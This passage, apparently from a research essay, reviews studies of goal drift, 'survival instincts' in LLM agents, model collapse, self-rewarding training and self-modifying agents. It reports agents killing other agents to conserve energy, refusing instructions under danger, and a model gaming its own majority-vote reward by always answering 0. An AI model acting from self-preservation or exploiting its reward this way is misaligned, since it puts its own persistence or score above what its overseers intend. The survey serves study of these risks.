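Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents had lost track of an instruction far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated one piece of text, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

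If the explanation is right, the agents kept pursuing the goal they had been practising, which still required them to trade, rather than exchanging a hard goal for an easy one. This is some evidence that accidental drift leads to another active goal more often than to a goal that is always satisfied. But the four models tested are now old, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer ones.

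### Survival without selection for it

Menezes expects only evolved systems to have a drive to persist. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such a drive in language models by putting them in a simulated world with limited food. Each agent lives on a grid, uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay still, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy with other agents, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

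In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 turns, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows how often six of the eight models attacked in the first experiment and followed the instruction in the second.

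| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, when told it was a game | Followed the instruction despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When the path to the treasure was safe, all six systems followed the instruction every time. Some refused when poison made the path dangerous. Fear of the poison could explain this, but so could the task itself, since an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure.

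All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six when it was also told that it was a player in a simulation game. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami call this the first evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents, but the results don't fit a single survival drive that is stronger in some models than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half the trials but always followed the instruction to enter the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away scarce energy in 83% of trials but usually refused to enter the poison. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

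The prompt may have encouraged the agents to think about survival, even without an instruction to do so. It gave them the option to "attack and kill" others, and a regular status report listed each agent's descendants and its age in "steps survived". When agents could reproduce but not attack or share, GPT-4o mini reproduced without being instructed to and the population grew exponentially, although reproduction was one of the few actions available.

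One experiment resembled the conditions under which a survival agent would become inert. In a world with two rich patches of food and a limit on population, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. Moving used twice as much energy as staying still, so an agent with nothing more to gain did better to rest. Agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring even though moving used just as much energy for them, which suggests that plentiful resources don't make every model inactive.

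Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that people often reason about survival in what they write, and language models pick up this reasoning by learning to predict that text. This would explain why one sentence about a game could change an agent's behaviour so much, since characters in games kill and die under different rules from people in real danger.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that training text can shape behaviour in this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained language models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, made the models more likely to behave that way. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.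 Tice and colleagues measured misalignment in general, so their result supports the imitation explanation but doesn't test whether it applies to survival.

If the explanation is right, a designed machine can acquire a drive to persist without evolving, by learning from beings that did evolve. Menezes would then be right that the drive came from evolution, but wrong to expect designed machines to lack it.

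Imitation and reasoning about goals are hard to separate in a model trained on human text. Such a model might protect itself because characters in stories do, or because it reasons that an agent that has been shut down can't finish its task. A model never trained on human text would be a better test. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models without any natural data in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, but they tested how well the models predict data, not whether they protect themselves.

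Szeider's agents showed no sign of a survival drive. None tried to continue beyond the end of a run, complained about existing in separate cycles, or asked for more abilities. But nothing threatened them, and they had only a memory and a way to send messages.

### Learning from their own output

An AI cut off from outside information might stagnate or lose abilities it already had. Researchers study a version of this by training each new model on text or images that the previous model produced. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that the models gradually lose information about the original data, which researchers call model collapse.

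Rare things are easily lost when each model learns from the previous model's output. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a text, and the next model learns from a sample of 100 words. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear in the sample. If it doesn't, the next model may never produce it, in which case later models that learn only from that model's output won't learn it either.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations. A finite sample leaves things out, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Larger samples directly address only the first.

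Larger samples can still help a great deal. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats model collapse as a random walk, in which each generation takes a step away from the original data. In a simple case, if each generation adds 0.01 to the variance of the error (how widely it spreads), the total after 100 generations is 1. If the sample doubles every generation, the added variance halves each time and the total never exceeds 0.02. The paper finds that samples have to grow even faster if each generation's estimates are biased.

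Developers can also keep the old data. If each generation adds a batch of generated data the same size as the original batch, a tenth of the collection is still original after nine generations, and a hundredth after 99. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the error levels off, and other work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse and that mixing in real data doesn't always prevent it. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since a model whose error levels off well above its starting point has stopped getting worse but is still worse than it was at the start.

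These results apply to an AI that no longer observes the world. A singleton could still get new data from telescopes, laboratories and sensors. Collapse also doesn't make a model inert, because the model can keep producing output even as the output gets worse.

A model can also learn from itself by judging its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers the same question several times and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, so no person needs to know the correct answer.

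Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can improve it at first. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers will be right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and training will tend to reinforce the mistake.

The improvement therefore has a limit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model initially has a 60% chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of 30 others, for an average of 54 correct answers. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, it will get 70 right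 and then stop improving.

The model can also get worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that performance may rise and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

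This model had reached a state much like the one Menezes describes, in which it got the highest possible score whatever the question. It still answered questions and even worked them out correctly, but the reward no longer gave it any reason to use the results.

Researchers have found ways to make self-judgment more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version. In experiments on mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply during training, while that of the new method's votes stayed steady. *G-Zero* (2026) claims to prove that models can improve using only internal feedback. One part of its system looks for questions that expose the model's weaknesses and supplies hints, and another part learns from the hints. But majority voting can also improve a model at first, so an initial gain doesn't show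 that the improvement would continue indefinitely.

The source of the reward seems to matter more than whether a human is involved. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, with rewards based on external checks. Rewards from the model itself worked on small, specialised sets of questions but ran into limits and collapsed in longer training, while external checks produced sustained improvement without the same collapse.

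Such checks are possible because some answers are much easier to verify than to find. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 10,403 takes some work, but anyone can check 101 × 103. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) treats AlphaZero as an early success of this approach. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. The paper's own method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human guidance to keep the questions a language model writes for itself from drifting off course or becoming too similar.

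Cowsik and colleagues went further by having a system search for computer programs whose output would be useful training data. They found that performance on several sets of natural data improved predictably with more computing power, even though the models had never trained on natural data. They describe this as an initial proof of concept. It suggests that an AI can learn without human data, though it doesn't show how far such learning could go.

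The Darwin Gödel Machine provides evidence about whether one self-modifying agent can keep improving. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared it with versions that lacked some of its features. Each version ran for 80 rounds.

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
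| The starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system, choosing parents from the whole archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version that kept only its latest working agent almost completely stagnated, although it continued to modify itself. A poor change made later improvements harder, and this version had no better agent to return to. The full system could also build on agents that looked unpromising, and its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

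This supports the idea that variety helps a system improve, but not that the variety has to come from rivals. The agents never competed for resources or survival. A singleton could keep a similar archive of its own earlier versions, as long as it had a reliable way to test them.

The archive also protected the system from becoming inert by accident. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, and the rest couldn't modify themselves any further. The researchers' program discarded the broken agents and continued with others. An agent with no backup would have about a 1 in 800 chance of still being able to edit code after ten changes, if each change carried this risk independently.

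The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), also selects among lines of descent, using a measure of a whole family of descendants to guide its search. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the tools and instructions around a language model but left the model itself unchanged. Some of its improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues substituted a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the redesigned agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the result rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further improvements.
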